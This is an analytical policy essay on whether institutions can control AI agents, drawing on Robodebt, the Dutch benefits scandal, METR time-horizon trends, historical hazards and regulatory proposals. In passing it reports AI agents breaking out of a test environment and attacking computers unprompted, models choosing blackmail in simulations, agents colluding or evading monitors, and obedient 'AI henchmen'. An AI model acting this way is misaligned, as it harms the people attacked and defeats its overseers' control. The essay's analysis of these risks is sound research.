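When a government agency automates its own decisions, the people harmed have to complain to the agency that chose the program, whereas a judge still decides a case that begins with an AI-written complaint. Australia's Robodebt scheme is the best-documented example of an agency automating its decisions. Between July 2015 and November 2019, it claimed unlawful debts from about 433,000 people who had received social security, using software that did little more than divide and compare figures.

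### How averaging produced false debts

Many Australian benefits depend on what a person earns each fortnight. Recipients reported these earnings to the Department of Human Services, which made the payments. Robodebt took a person's annual income from tax records, spread it evenly over the year's fortnights and compared the result with what the person had reported. If the average was higher, the person had to explain the difference. If they didn't, the department treated it as undeclared income and demanded some of the benefit back.

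Suppose a student earns $1,000 a fortnight for 13 fortnights, then claims a benefit for the other 13 and truthfully reports earning nothing. The annual income is $13,000, or $500 a fortnight on average, so the student appears to have hidden $500 in each of the 13 benefit fortnights. If the benefit falls by 50 cents for every dollar earned above $100, the false debt is:

13 × 0.5 × ($500 − $100) = $2,600

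Peter Whiteford, who wrote an expert report on averaging for the later public inquiry, explains in The Conversation that students were especially exposed because the tax year and the academic year do not coincide. The scheme also reached back to the 2010–11 tax year, so some people needed payslips more than five years old to disprove their alleged debts.

The government collected the money from later benefits, tax refunds and bank accounts, as Justice Jonathan Beach (2026) describes in *Prygodicz v Commonwealth of Australia (Robodebt settlement)*. It also used private debt collectors, according to the Federal Court of Australia's *Prygodicz v Commonwealth of Australia (No 2)* (2021). The two judgments give these totals, in Australian dollars.

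| | Amount | People |
|---|---|---|
| Debts claimed unlawfully | At least $1.763 billion | About 433,000 |
| Money collected on those debts, which the government later promised to refund | About $751 million | About 381,000 |
| First settlement, 2021 | $112 million | About 394,000 |
| Second settlement, 2026 | Up to $548.5 million, including $475 million in compensation | Claims not yet assessed |

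### Why lawyers, tribunals and complaints did not stop it

In late 2014, before the scheme began, lawyers at the Department of Social Services, which was responsible for benefits policy, warned that averaging might not be consistent with the law. In February 2015, officials told ministers that the plan would need new legislation. The proposal that went to Cabinet in March did not mention averaging and said that no legislation was necessary. The proposal was part of a package that officials expected to save $1.7 billion over five years, mostly through what became Robodebt.

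The Royal Commission found that Scott Morrison, then social services minister and later prime minister, had allowed Cabinet to be misled by not asking why the legal advice had apparently changed. Morrison rejected the finding.

People who appealed to the Administrative Appeals Tribunal often won, and many rulings rejected averaging. But a first-level ruling settled only one person's debt, and the tribunal did not normally publish it. An appeal by the government to the second level would have made the cases public, but the government never appealed, according to the University of Sydney (2023). The Department of Human Services felt free to reject the tribunal's reasoning and carried on, according to the Royal Commission's findings as reported in The Canberra Times.

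After heavy press criticism, the department paused the scheme in January 2017, and the Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about federal agencies, began an inquiry. In April the Ombudsman concluded that the scheme was operating lawfully, and the department resumed it. The National Anti-Corruption Commission's *Operation Myrtleford* (2026) found that a senior official had intentionally misled the Ombudsman. The human services minister had meanwhile used information about benefit recipients in the media to discourage criticism, which the Royal Commission called an abuse of power.

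In 2018, after another tribunal ruling, the Department of Social Services asked an outside law firm for advice, as Lawyers Weekly reports. The firm advised in a draft that averaging was unlawful. The department left the advice as a draft, and the scheme ran for another year.

### What ended the scheme, and what it cost

In February 2019, Madeleine Masterton brought the first test case to reach the Federal Court. The government cancelled her debt just before the hearing, so there was no longer a dispute to decide. It also cancelled Deanna Amato's debt, but would not pay interest on the money it had already taken. According to the University of Sydney account, that refusal allowed her case to continue.

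In September 2019 the Solicitor-General, the government's second most senior law officer, advised that the averaging did not comply with social security law. In November the government stopped claiming debts based on averages alone, and the court declared Amato's debt invalid.

The judge who approved the 2021 settlement called the scheme a massive failure of public administration but saw little evidence that ministers or officials had known it was unlawful. A new government, elected in May 2022, set up the Royal Commission, which published thousands of documents, many of which had not been available to the victims' lawyers in 2021. These documents supported a claim for misfeasance in public office, which requires that officials knew they were acting unlawfully or were recklessly indifferent to whether they were.

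Beach approved a second settlement on that basis in June 2026. Most people who repaid a false debt can take $1,750 without further proof or ask for an individual assessment, which allows up to $50,000 for psychiatric illness. Some bereaved relatives can also claim, because the judge accepted that many documented deaths were connected to the debts. The last payments are due in July 2028, 13 years after the scheme began.

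SBS News' *Robodebt victims share in millions as Australia's largest-ever class action settlement approved* (2026) reports that Robodebt cost the government more than $2.4 billion and that about 125,000 claimants registered. That figure matches the sum of the cancelled debts and the two settlements, so most of it is money the government had no right to demand.

Few individuals faced consequences. The National Anti-Corruption Commission investigated six people and found that two officials had engaged in serious corrupt conduct, one by misleading the Ombudsman and the other by misleading colleagues preparing the Cabinet proposal. It cleared the other four, including Morrison, of corruption. It did not refer the two officials to prosecutors, because their key admissions could not be used in a criminal trial.

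### The Dutch childcare benefits scandal

The Dutch tax authority wrongly treated tens of thousands of parents as fraudsters, mostly in the 2010s. Parents who could not document a small part of their childcare costs often had to repay a whole year's benefit. From 2013 the authority used a statistical model to score applications for risk and choose which ones to check. One of the risk factors was whether the applicant had Dutch nationality. Amnesty International reported in 2021 that the officials who checked these applications received no explanation of the scores.

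The highest Dutch administrative court upheld the all-or-nothing repayments until October 2019. A parliamentary inquiry then condemned the authority, the courts and parliament itself, and the government resigned in January 2021. In Australia the tribunal read the law correctly but the department ignored it, whereas the Dutch courts accepted the harsh reading for years.

Neither Australia nor the Netherlands used anything like an AI agent. Robodebt's arithmetic was simple enough for a spreadsheet, and the Dutch model only ranked applications. A more capable program might have detected that students' earnings vary from fortnight to fortnight, but officials already knew that averaging income was legally doubtful. Both scandals therefore provide evidence about oversight, but little about the dangers of machine intelligence. Automation added scale, because a department can send hundreds of thousands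 of letters without asking an employee to take responsibility for each one.

### How agencies use AI agents now

Official counts of AI use rarely separate agents from other tools. The American budget office's inventory, published in April 2026, lists 3,611 uses at 56 federal agencies, up 105% from 1,757 a year earlier, though the news site FedScoop puts the increase at 70%. Global Government Forum's *Number of AI use cases in the US federal government* (2026) notes that agencies had deployed or piloted only 1,818 of the listed uses. Brookings' *Assessing the state of AI adoption across the federal government* (2026) finds that use is concentrated in a few large agencies.

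The *Cross-agency survey of use cases for artificial intelligence (AI)* from New Zealand's Government Digital Delivery Agency lists 545 uses, twice the previous total, at 59 public bodies. Agentic AI was the third most common type. Most uses were meant to help employees, but more than half also supported services to the public, at least indirectly. The figures show fast adoption, but not how many decisions agents make or how often officials overrule them.

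American rules are strictest for "high-impact" AI, whose output is a main basis for decisions that significantly affect people's rights, safety or access to services. Under an April 2025 budget office memo, agencies must test and monitor these systems and, where appropriate, offer people a timely human review and a chance to appeal. An agency's own chief AI officer can waive these requirements. GovExec's *Agencies report over 3,000 AI use cases in 2025* (2026) counts 445 high-impact uses, 215 of them at the Department of Veterans Affairs.

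European data protection law restricts decisions that a machine makes alone, though governments can authorise them through statutes that include safeguards. An agency might try to avoid the restriction by having an official approve whatever the machine recommends. The EU's highest court made this harder in 2023, when it ruled that a credit score itself counts as the decision if a lender relies heavily on it.

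The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme (2023) made 57 recommendations. For automated decisions, it called for a clear path to review, a plain-language explanation, published algorithms and a body with the power to audit them. It also recommended publishing important first-level tribunal rulings and creating a legal duty to help the Ombudsman.

If Robodebt's rules had been published, any expert could have quickly spotted the faulty averaging step. Publishing the rules for an agent built on a language model would reveal less, because no short formula produces its decisions. To find its faults, outside experts would also need test results and a sample of real cases.

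Appeals alone are a poor measure of errors. Suppose an agent decides a million claims a year and gets 2% of them wrong. If one in 20 of the 20,000 people affected appeals and wins, the agency would count only 1,000 errors and could report an error rate of 0.1%. An auditor who rechecked 5,000 decisions at random would find about 100 errors, or 2%.

### Automated agencies and the four tests

Robodebt eventually passed the first test, since the Australian government admitted that the debts had no proper legal basis and paid the people it had accused. Until then, those people had to prove their innocence. On the second test, the department could have stopped at any time, but it had promised savings, and taxpayers would bear any compensation. Robodebt brought in money for four years, whereas Knight Capital's shareholders lost money within an hour when its program failed.

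It failed the third test because the government kept claiming debts for almost three years after the public criticism of late 2016. Results on the fourth test varied by institution. The department was supposed to pay people what the law allowed and did the opposite. The tribunal decided its cases properly but could not change the policy. The Ombudsman relied on false information and reached the wrong conclusion. The Federal Court and the Royal Commission did their jobs well, but late.

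### Gradual disempowerment

All four tests assume that somebody with power still wants institutions to serve people. In *Gradual Disempowerment*, Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) question whether this would remain true if AI took over most human work. Their argument has six steps.

1. Governments, markets and cultures mostly produce what people want, but nothing in their design guarantees this.
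2. People steer them deliberately, by voting and by choosing what to buy. They also have influence simply because these systems cannot run without human work and thought.
3. If AI does the work, the second kind of influence disappears and the first becomes weaker.
4. Some systems already reward outcomes that are bad for people, such as addictive products. AI may pursue those rewards more effectively.
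5. The damage spreads from one system to another. A company that profits from replacing workers, for example, can spend the profits on changing public policy.
6. If all these systems drift the same way, people could lose the ability to command resources or affect decisions, perhaps to the point where they cannot meet basic needs.

Kulveit and colleagues focus on how governments depend on their citizens for taxes, force and law. A government funded by taxes on its citizens' work has a reason to educate them and keep them reasonably content. It also needs soldiers and police, who can refuse an order, and officials and judges, who can interpret a harsh rule leniently. A government with AI systems in these roles, paid for by taxes on AI companies, would need much less from its population. The closest existing parallel in the paper is the "rentier state", which is funded by income such as oil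 revenue and has less need to listen to its citizens.

This can happen through decisions that are each lawful and sensible. A ministry may replace clerks because software is cheaper, and a company may replace managers because its rivals have. Services may even improve. Kulveit and colleagues expect institutions that hold back to lose ground to those that automate.

### Objections and replies

One objection is that people's legal control over institutions does not depend on their economic usefulness. Voters can dismiss a government and shareholders can dismiss a board, whoever does the work. Pensioners supply little labour and often pay less tax than workers, but politicians court them because they vote. Robodebt's victims also had little economic leverage, yet an election led to the inquiry that secured most of their compensation.

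Kulveit and colleagues reply that elections could continue but matter less. Politicians might rely on AI to advise them, draft laws and even explain existing law, and voters might not understand the results well enough to object. Pensioners are also an imperfect comparison, because they live in states that still depend on their children's work.

The evidence from oil is mixed. Norway stayed democratic after it found oil, but it was already a democracy. In a 2011 study, the political scientists Stephen Haber and Victor Menaldo followed countries over long periods and did not find that oil generally made governments more authoritarian. The comparison with rentier states therefore makes the third step plausible but does not prove it.

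A more hopeful objection is that agents could strengthen oversight. An agent with access to the tribunal's rulings could have detected within minutes that the government kept losing cases over averaging, and one offered free of charge could have drafted an appeal for each of the 433,000 people. Kulveit and colleagues themselves propose AI delegates that would represent people's interests at machine speed.

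Giving citizens AI agents to contest decisions would have helped with the part of Robodebt that depended on secrecy, but less with the department's refusal to accept rulings it had already received. Mass appeals could also lengthen court queues. The agent's supplier matters too, because a citizen may be contesting a decision with an agent from the same company that sold the agency its system.

Governments might regulate markets and voters might restrain governments, but Kulveit and colleagues argue that institutions' influence on one another can also do harm, as corporate influence over legislation already does. Fixing a problem in one institution can also move it to another. If a government taxed AI companies and paid everyone an income, citizens would depend on the government more than it depended on them. Alaska has paid residents a yearly dividend from its oil wealth since 1982. Many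 voters strongly defend the dividend, but since 2016 the state has usually paid less than the original formula would give.

The argument also assumes that AI keeps improving until it can replace people almost everywhere. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026), a critique of such scenarios, identifies uninterrupted technological progress as an assumption they share. Progress in 2026 has made that assumption easier to accept, but the sixth step also requires voters, courts and legislatures in many countries to fail to react at the same time, and for a long time. The argument includes good reasons to think that reacting would have substantial downsides, but it doesn't show that nobody would react.

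### What would count as evidence

Robodebt cannot show whether democratic control would survive if a state stopped depending on its people for labour and taxes, because Australia still depended on them at the time. Workers' share of American national income had also stayed near 60% for over a century when Kulveit and colleagues wrote. The loss of dependence that drives their argument has therefore barely begun, so the survival of democratic control so far is weak evidence against them.

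Proposed measures include AI's share of the economy, the fraction of major corporate decisions made mainly by AI, the complexity of legislation, and the role of AI in courts, policymaking and security. Most of these would measure how widely organisations use AI. To detect lost influence, researchers would have to find that as institutions need people less, they also respond to them less.

Reliance on wage taxes will probably fall faster for some governments than for others, so comparing them could test the argument. It would gain real support if policy followed public opinion less closely where that reliance fell fastest, with election laws unchanged. Finding that governments stayed just as responsive after wage taxes had become a minor source of revenue would be strong evidence against it.

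Agencies could run a smaller test now by adding cases with known mistakes to those that officials review and counting how many the officials catch. Officials might rarely overrule the agent because it is good or because nobody is really checking, and the planted mistakes would show which. Repeating the test every year would show whether human review was weakening while the written rules stayed the same.

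## What the cases share and where AI agents break the pattern

Australia's government could have stopped Robodebt at any time in the four years it ran. California's DMV closed the freeways to Waymo two days after Waymo's cars drove into roadworks. The table compares the nine cases, and its last column gives the rough time from the first serious harm, or from the start of the activity, to a rule that worked.

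| Case | Who answered | With what assets | Point of control | How visible the harm was | Years until a rule worked |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Steam boilers | The owner, and later an insurer | Often too few on the rivers | Port licence, insurer's inspection | Obvious at once | 36 for steamboats |
| Corporations | The company | Its own property, sometimes very little | State register | Varied with the wrong | 98, to criminal liability |
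| Trading programs | A licensed broker | The broker's capital | The exchange | Within minutes | About 2, to price bands |
| Driverless cars | The permit holder | A rich parent company | State permit | On public roads | None, as permits came before paid rides, but some fixes have failed |
| Shopping agents | Usually the user | The user's own money | Store account, card network | Clear to the buyer, often hidden from the shop | Contract rule ready in advance, access rule unsettled |
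| July 2026 break-ins | OpenAI, by its own admission | Very large | Only the developer's own computers | The main victim noticed first, others not at all | Not yet |
| Insurers | The policyholder, with the insurer behind it if the policy covers AI | Up to about $50 million a policy | The policy | Few claims so far | Not yet |
| AI-made submissions | Lawyers by name, bug reporters often not at all | A law licence, or nothing | Court filing, reporting page | Only after someone checks | Courts: not after 3. Curl: under 1, then a new problem |
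| Automated agencies | The government | Taxpayers' money | Courts | Clear to each victim, scattered for everyone else | More than 4 |

Nine cases are too few for statistics, and they differ in many ways, so comparisons within a case are better evidence. In 1852 Congress changed who paid the steamboat inspector and what he had to test, and explosions fell well below their earlier trend, though boilers were improving anyway. Trading programs and pricing programs are similar software, but only trading programs have to go through an exchange, and only they came under control quickly. Courts can suspend a lawyer, but a banned bug reporter can return by opening a new account.

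### Conditions behind the successes

Five conditions recur where absorption worked.

- **Something to lose.** Victims or officials could find a party that stood to lose money or a licence it could not easily replace.
- **A point of control.** The activity had to pass through a port, an exchange or a permit office.
- **Harm that outsiders could see and count.** Explosions made the newspapers, and exchanges record every order.
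- **Time to learn.** The machine changed slowly, or the number in use grew slowly, compared with the rules.
- **Independent checkers.** Someone who did not depend on the owner knew enough to find faults and had a reason to look.

No single institution supplied all five. Boiler safety needed engineers to write the safety code, states to enforce it and insurers to inspect the boilers. Nagar and Eaves (2026), in *Will AI Produce the Next Great Divergence?*, describe a similar pattern in the Industrial Revolution, when corporations raised the capital for factories and British fire insurers made the factories safer to finance. They conclude that institutions adapt together, each shaping the others. If that is right, a good liability law will achieve little while insurers exclude AI and nobody can trace an agent to its operator.

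### What each feature of agents takes away

**Speed** leaves people no time to learn from a fault while it is happening. Knight Capital lost about $10 million a minute while its staff made the problem worse. Speed is less of a problem for automatic rules than for human supervision, because a limit that blocks orders automatically acts as fast as the program it restrains. An agent on the open internet is harder to restrain because it may never run into such a limit.

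**Easy copying** also gives institutions less time to learn, because the number of agents can grow much faster than the number of cars did. It spreads faults, as the school bus recall showed, but it can spread repairs just as fast when one company controls every copy. Once thousands of people have downloaded a model, nobody can push a repair to their copies.

AI agents have no assets and no fear of punishment, so legal penalties don't deter them. Corporations posed part of this problem because they cannot be imprisoned, and courts responded by seizing their property and holding their managers to account. A similar approach works for agents only if a court can identify the person or company that deployed them and collect damages.

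**Unstable identity** makes it hard to find the party with something to lose. Ooki DAO's members avoided court by staying anonymous, but the DAO kept one name and one website. An agent's operator can change both in seconds, leaving customers, insurers and police without the record they would rely on.

**The volume** of AI agents' output overwhelms the people who check it. Curl's volunteers could not keep up with worthless reports in 2025 and struggled with good ones in 2026. No earlier technology in the table overwhelmed inspectors in this way. More steamboats required more inspections, but the owners' fees could pay for them.

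**Entry into institutions** threatens the independence of the people who check them. If an agency, its auditor and a citizen appealing its decision all use the same company's model, they may all miss the same mistake. Robodebt shows that an institution can ignore its checkers even without AI, so this feature worsens an existing weakness.

Agents' speed and lack of assets therefore look manageable, because exchanges and company law have already dealt with versions of them. Their volume and their entry into institutions have no comparable precedent. The July break-ins also fit the pattern only partly, because OpenAI's computers were an excellent point of control but no outside authority was watching them.

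### The pacing problem

People who expect institutions to fail usually argue that AI changes faster than law. The best-known measure of how fast AI agents improve comes from the research group METR, which pays skilled people to complete software tasks and records how long they take. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains that the group then gives the same tasks to an AI agent and fits a curve showing how the chance of success falls as tasks get longer. The task length at which the curve crosses 50% is the agent's time horizon, which measures how hard a task the agent can do, not how long it can run by itself.

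GPT-5, released in August 2025, had a time horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes. By May 2026, METR was warning that its tasks could not reliably measure time horizons above 16 hours. Nagar and Eaves say the time horizon doubles every seven months, while Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) gives a figure of four months. The table shows how much the time horizon would grow at each rate in the time institutions took to act in these cases.

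| Time taken | What institutions did in that time | Growth if doubling every 7 months | Growth if doubling every 4 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 months | Congress debated the July break-ins and passed nothing | 1.6 times | 2.4 times |
| 9 months | Amazon's suit against Perplexity reached its first appeal ruling | 2.4 times | 4.8 times |
| 18 months | Most of the SAFE AI Act would take effect, if Congress passed it | 6 times | 23 times |
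| 25 months | The SEC approved price bands after the Flash Crash | 12 times | 76 times |
| 36 months | State bars were still proposing citation rules after *Mata* | 35 times | 512 times |

Congress took 36 years to pass an effective steamboat law. No technology could keep doubling every few months for that long, and western steamboat engines had stopped changing much by then.

These multiples exaggerate the gap in some ways. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) reanalysed 228 tasks and 26 AI systems and found that 2-minute and 30-minute tasks are almost equally hard for AI. Going from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold increases. The trend seems more reliable than any single estimate of a time horizon. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) varied how METR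 estimates human completion times. This changed the doubling time by less than 10%, but a systematic error in those times could change the horizons by a factor of 2.3.

A more serious objection is that METR's tasks are too tidy. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares forecasts based on METR's measure with data OpenAI and Google published on their staff's use of AI. At an 80% success rate, the task lengths forecast for the same models were 33 times OpenAI's figure and 41 times Google's. One extrapolation gave the best models a task length of 26.7 hours in September 2026, 133 times OpenAI's estimate of about 12 minutes.

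METR has found a similar weakness. In November, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) updated the measurements. According to Newsroom America, the update includes longer and more open-ended tasks, one of which asked models to design new tests of AI. METR's staff found none of the resulting designs useful.

This objection weakens the pacing argument for office work but barely affects it for hacking. An agent that tries to break into a computer finds out at once whether it has succeeded, and developers can train agents quickly on problems with checkable answers. An attacker also needs much less reliability than an employer. An accountant who got only one set of books in ten right would be useless, but an attacker can use an agent that gets into one computer in ten. If the agent tries 20 computers and the attempts are independent,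 its chance of entering at least one is 1 − 0.9²⁰, or about 88%.

How badly a rule falls behind also depends on what it regulates. An approved list of safety tests may be out of date within months, while a duty to pay for damage can remain useful through many generations of models. The American rule that programs can form contracts dates from 1999 and still works. Existing law can sometimes be applied quickly too. Blycha and colleagues report that California sued OpenAI on 16 November 2026, four months after the Hugging Face attack. The state alleges that OpenAI endangered the public by testing powerful models without adequate safeguards, and misled people about its safety. The lawsuit is only a first step, but California could file it without a new statute.

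General law works best where a fitting rule already exists. Nagar and Eaves cite a 2024 study in which American social media platforms removed sexual deepfakes that users reported as copyright infringement but left up those reported as privacy violations. Only copyright law gave the platforms a reason to act. *Superintelligence and Law* therefore calls it naive to assume that the legal order will adapt by itself. The paper also recalls a prediction from the 1990s that society would reject autonomous agents unless someone could make them safe, but people adopted them anyway.

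Hadfield thinks governments now face a knowledge problem as well as a pacing problem, because developers keep most of what they know about advanced models to themselves. *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (METR, 2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, to avoid helping competitors. *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead et al., 2026) reports METR's central estimate that Anthropic was advancing about twice as fast as it had historically, with anything from 1.3 to 3 times plausible. A legislator could not check which end of that range was right.

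### Will agents have to wait for institutions?

The economist Kevin Bryan gives a reason to think institutions have more time than the METR chart suggests. In *Agentic AI as a Social Phenomenon* (2025), a reply to Hadfield and Koh, he argues that the most valuable uses of agents require changes in organisations, contracts and law. He ranks five challenges from easiest to hardest.

1. People must be able to explain the task to the agent.
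2. The agent must actually try to do it.
3. The plan must still work once other people and agents react to it.
4. The agent must get information and help from others.
5. Partners, customers and regulators must let it act.

Only the first two are mainly technical. Bryan illustrates the others with a farmer in 1885 who has heard about electricity and the petrol engine. The farmer could easily imagine a brighter kitchen and a faster trip to market, but the big gains came from tractors and electric pumps. Tractors needed new ploughs, larger farms, grain silos and mechanics, and thirty years later the farmer would still have been waiting for many of them.

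Agents may face similar delays. An agent could negotiate a 20,000-page contract covering every contingency, but Bryan asks who would sign it, and whether the signer should be liable for something no human could read. A car maker's agent would need information from employees, some of whom would hide what they knew to protect their jobs. Uncertain law also slows adoption. Nagar and Eaves cite a European Commission survey in which firms named liability among the main obstacles to adopting AI.

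Bryan is writing about benefits and does not claim that harms will be delayed too. His list of challenges suggests that many will not be. An agent that attacks a company has to overcome the first challenge and perhaps the second, getting an agent to do what its user wants, but it does not need the victim's cooperation. It steals the information it lacks and acts without permission. OpenAI's agents in July attacked without being asked to, so failing the second challenge made them more dangerous.

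Flooding is similar, because courts and bug-reporting pages are designed to accept submissions from strangers. They can stop accepting submissions, as curl did for a month, but that also shuts out people with something important to report. Attackers may still have to wait for some things, such as a way to launder stolen money, so institutions retain some power against crime.

Bryan's argument therefore holds for agents that need someone's consent, such as trading agents and shopping agents that shops can recognise. For those, reluctance works as a safeguard, because a bank that refuses to deal with unidentified agents has a way to control them. Bryan wants firms to loosen such arrangements so that society benefits sooner, but firms would do better to find out first which arrangements also keep dangerous agents out.

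### Leaded petrol and asbestos

People who argue that society always adapts tend to pick technologies that it controlled. Leaded petrol and asbestos make a less encouraging pair.

Researchers at General Motors discovered in 1921 that a lead compound stopped engines from knocking, and leaded petrol went on sale in the United States in 1923. The next year, five workers at a New Jersey refinery died of lead poisoning. Sales stopped for about a year, until a committee appointed by the Surgeon General found no good grounds for a ban. The committee recommended further research with public money, but the industry paid for most of the research over the next four decades. American regulators began reducing the lead in petrol in the 1970s and banned it for road vehicles from 1996, 73 years after it went on sale. Algeria, the last country to sell it for cars, stopped in 2021. McFarland, Hauer and Reuben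 estimated in 2022 that leaded petrol had lowered Americans' IQ by about 824 million points in total, an average of 2.6 points each.

This failure happened even though two of the five conditions were present from the start. The Ethyl Corporation, which General Motors and Standard Oil of New Jersey owned together, had plenty of money, and the fuel passed through a limited number of refineries. But people could not see the harm, because nobody notices a child losing two or three IQ points. There were also no checkers independent of the seller, since the industry funded the scientists who knew most about lead. Once independent researchers had shown the damage and regulators acted, the limited number of refineries made the ban fairly easy to enforce.

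Asbestos is even stronger evidence against the idea that liability will eventually correct a harmful industry. A British factory inspector described the danger of the dust in 1898, and Britain regulated dust in some asbestos factories from 1931. But mesothelioma, a cancer that asbestos causes, often appears 30 or 40 years after a worker breathes the fibres. American courts began holding manufacturers strictly liable for failing to warn workers in 1973, and the largest, Johns-Manville, filed for bankruptcy in 1982. By 2002 about 730,000 Americans had made claims. The research organisation RAND estimated that companies and insurers had spent $70 billion on them, of which claimants received about 42%. Britain banned asbestos in 1999, and the United States banned the last type in use in 2024. By the time courts held companies liable, most of the harmful decisions had already been made, and many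 of the people who made them had retired or died.

AI agents can cause both quick and slow harm. A car in a construction zone or a collapsing share price is visible at once, like a boiler explosion. The harm is slower to appear, as it was with lead, when learning programs keep prices slightly too high, malicious code goes unfound, or professionals gradually lose their skills. Evidence about these slow harms may depend on the companies responsible, as it did with lead. METR's arrangement with Anthropic is better in one respect, because METR could tell the public that evidence was missing and whether its conclusions relied on that evidence.

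### Agents that obey the law

Proposals to register agents would help victims find someone who can be held liable, and compulsory insurance would provide more money for compensation. Neither would make the agent itself unwilling to do wrong. In *Law-Following AI*, O'Keefe, Ramakrishnan and colleagues (2025) want the law to impose duties on AI agents about as broad as those on people. They also want it to require developers to build agents that are loyal to their users only within the law and refuse orders to break it.

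Earlier writers imagined programmers translating a few laws into code. O'Keefe and colleagues argue that this is no longer necessary, because AI models can read ordinary legal texts, search for recent changes and ask a lawyer about hard cases. They think law-following AI would be especially useful in government, where legal immunity often protects officials and the state from lawsuits. A government may rely on its employees to refuse unlawful orders, and one staffed by AI agents that obey such orders, which O'Keefe and colleagues call "AI henchmen," would lose that safeguard. *The Law-Following AI Framework* (2025) notes that the proposal builds on ordinary agency law, which assumes that human agents must still obey the law while working for someone else.

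Someone must decide which law the agent follows. *Legal Alignment for Safe and Ethical AI* (Kolt, Caputo and colleagues, 2026) lists several places whose law could apply to a single action, including where the agent operates, where its servers are, where the developer or user is, and where the people it affects live. Many crimes also depend on intent, which is difficult to apply to software. Kolt and colleagues regard obeying the law as a minimum for safe behaviour, not a complete solution.

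The cases suggest two further difficulties. An agent can understand a rule without obeying it, as OpenAI's agents showed in July. Official interpretations can also be wrong. Until 2019, the Australian government treated Robodebt as lawful and the highest Dutch administrative court supported the harsh benefit rules. An obedient agent might have followed both interpretations. O'Keefe and colleagues' proposal would help most when orders are plainly criminal, and when developers would otherwise not train agents to follow the law at all. It cannot stop someone from downloading a model and training the obedience out of it.

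### Licensed private regulators

Hadfield and Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, propose to address the knowledge problem by creating a market for regulation. The government would choose the outcomes, such as driverless cars having fewer accidents than human drivers. Licensed private companies would compete to work out the technical requirements and check that developers met them. Each developer would have to hire one of these regulators and stay in good standing with it. The government would supervise the regulators and could suspend or revoke their licences.

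Competition would give these companies a reason to invest in better tests, and they could pay salaries that government agencies cannot match. The closest existing model is FINRA, which regulates American brokers under the SEC's supervision. But FINRA has no competitors, and Hadfield cites critics who think it now behaves like a government agency.

The danger is that developers would choose the most lenient regulator. Steamboat owners paid the inspectors under the 1838 act, and many of the inspections were worthless. Hadfield replies that a private regulator's market share drops to zero if the government finds that it has failed or taken bribes, so it has more to lose than a politician who wants campaign donations. She concedes that the system depends entirely on the government's ability to supervise the regulators.

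That ability depends on how often the harm occurs. Officials can count car crashes or false citations and soon discover which regulator is too lenient. Hartford's boiler inspectors also had many explosions to learn from. A lenient regulator is harder to detect when disasters are rare. Suppose the government wants each developer's risk of causing a catastrophe to stay below 1 in 10,000 a year, and one private regulator lets ten developers run a risk of 1 in 1,000. There is still about a 90% chance (0.999¹⁰⁰) that nothing happens over ten years, and the regulator looks as good as its stricter rivals. For catastrophic risks, officials would have to judge the quality of the tests directly, which requires much of the expertise that Hadfield says they lack. The scheme also needs enough customers for several regulators to compete, but only a few companies build the most advanced models.

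### Rules built into the environment

Other proposals try to recreate the exchange, where a program cannot trade without passing through controls. In *Institutional AI*, Pierucci, Galisai and colleagues (2026) argue that training cannot guarantee an agent's behaviour, partly because agents that behave well alone may learn to collude when they interact. They cite simulated tests in which leading models sometimes chose blackmail while acknowledging that it broke the rules.

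Their remedy is a "governance graph", a formal map of who may take which action, what monitors can detect, the penalty for each violation and how reviewers handle the evidence. Suppose an agent gains 10 points from colluding, and a monitor catches collusion 40% of the time. A 20-point penalty is too small, because the expected loss is only 8 points. A 30-point penalty raises the expected loss to 12, so an agent that pursues points does better by competing. Monitoring keeps pace with the agents, which courts cannot do. Blycha and colleagues' system would also check actions as they happen, and would let the responsible person revoke the agent's authority.

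These controls are strong only where agents have to use the environment. A company can impose them on agents that work in its warehouse, and a marketplace can impose them on its sellers. OpenAI's test environment was supposed to contain its agents, but they got out. Penalties also work only if an agent tries to avoid them, and it might do so by learning to evade the monitor instead of following the rules. Whoever writes the rules also gains power over everyone inside, as Amazon has over shopping agents. The SEC oversees securities exchanges, and a marketplace for agents would need similar oversight.

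### Slowing development on purpose

Developers could also give institutions more time by slowing down. Anthropic's chief executive argues in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) that AI development should slow but not stop, because a pause would let authoritarian states get ahead and delay the technology's benefits. He proposes a law requiring risk assessments, outside testing and evaluators inside AI companies. It would also make companies wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much more capable model to help build the next one.

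Anthropic has taken some steps on its own. *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* (Lotz, 2026) reports that Amodei announced a training delay on 30 November, and *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes the details. Anthropic delayed pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, for its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. It wanted time to improve the model's alignment and the security of its weights, the numbers that make up the model and that a thief could copy. Amodei called this delay very substantial, because leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. As an experiment, Anthropic will also wait 14 days before using a new frontier model for capabilities research.

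The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, welcomed these steps but estimated that they would have little effect. *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* (Lifland, 2026) gives the group's median forecasts.

| Measure | Estimated delay |
|---|---|
| Six-week delay to one pretraining run | 2 to 3 days before dangerous capabilities arrive |
| 14-day wait, for every new model | About 2 weeks before AI fully automates AI research, and 4 weeks before it can do nearly all office work |
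| 60- to 90-day wait, for every new model | About 2 months and 3.5 to 5 months respectively |

The first figure is so small because research continues while pretraining is on hold, and Lifland thinks the model slightly underestimates the delay. The forecasts also come from people who expect AI to automate AI research during 2027 unless someone deliberately slows it down. If Naam is right that progress on real work is much slower, institutions have more time and need the delay less.

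The two sides disagree most about what a slowdown can achieve without China. Amodei believes that the right choices can make the risks very small, and he favours talks with China alongside limits on chip exports. Lifland thinks safety requires many years of slowdown, far longer than America's lead over China, and wants to pause research now while trying to negotiate an international agreement. A company that slows down alone also risks losing its lead to a less careful rival. Amodei replies that good practices spread because engineers and customers choose companies that have them. That may be true of practices that are easy to adopt, but long delays are a much bigger sacrifice for a company.

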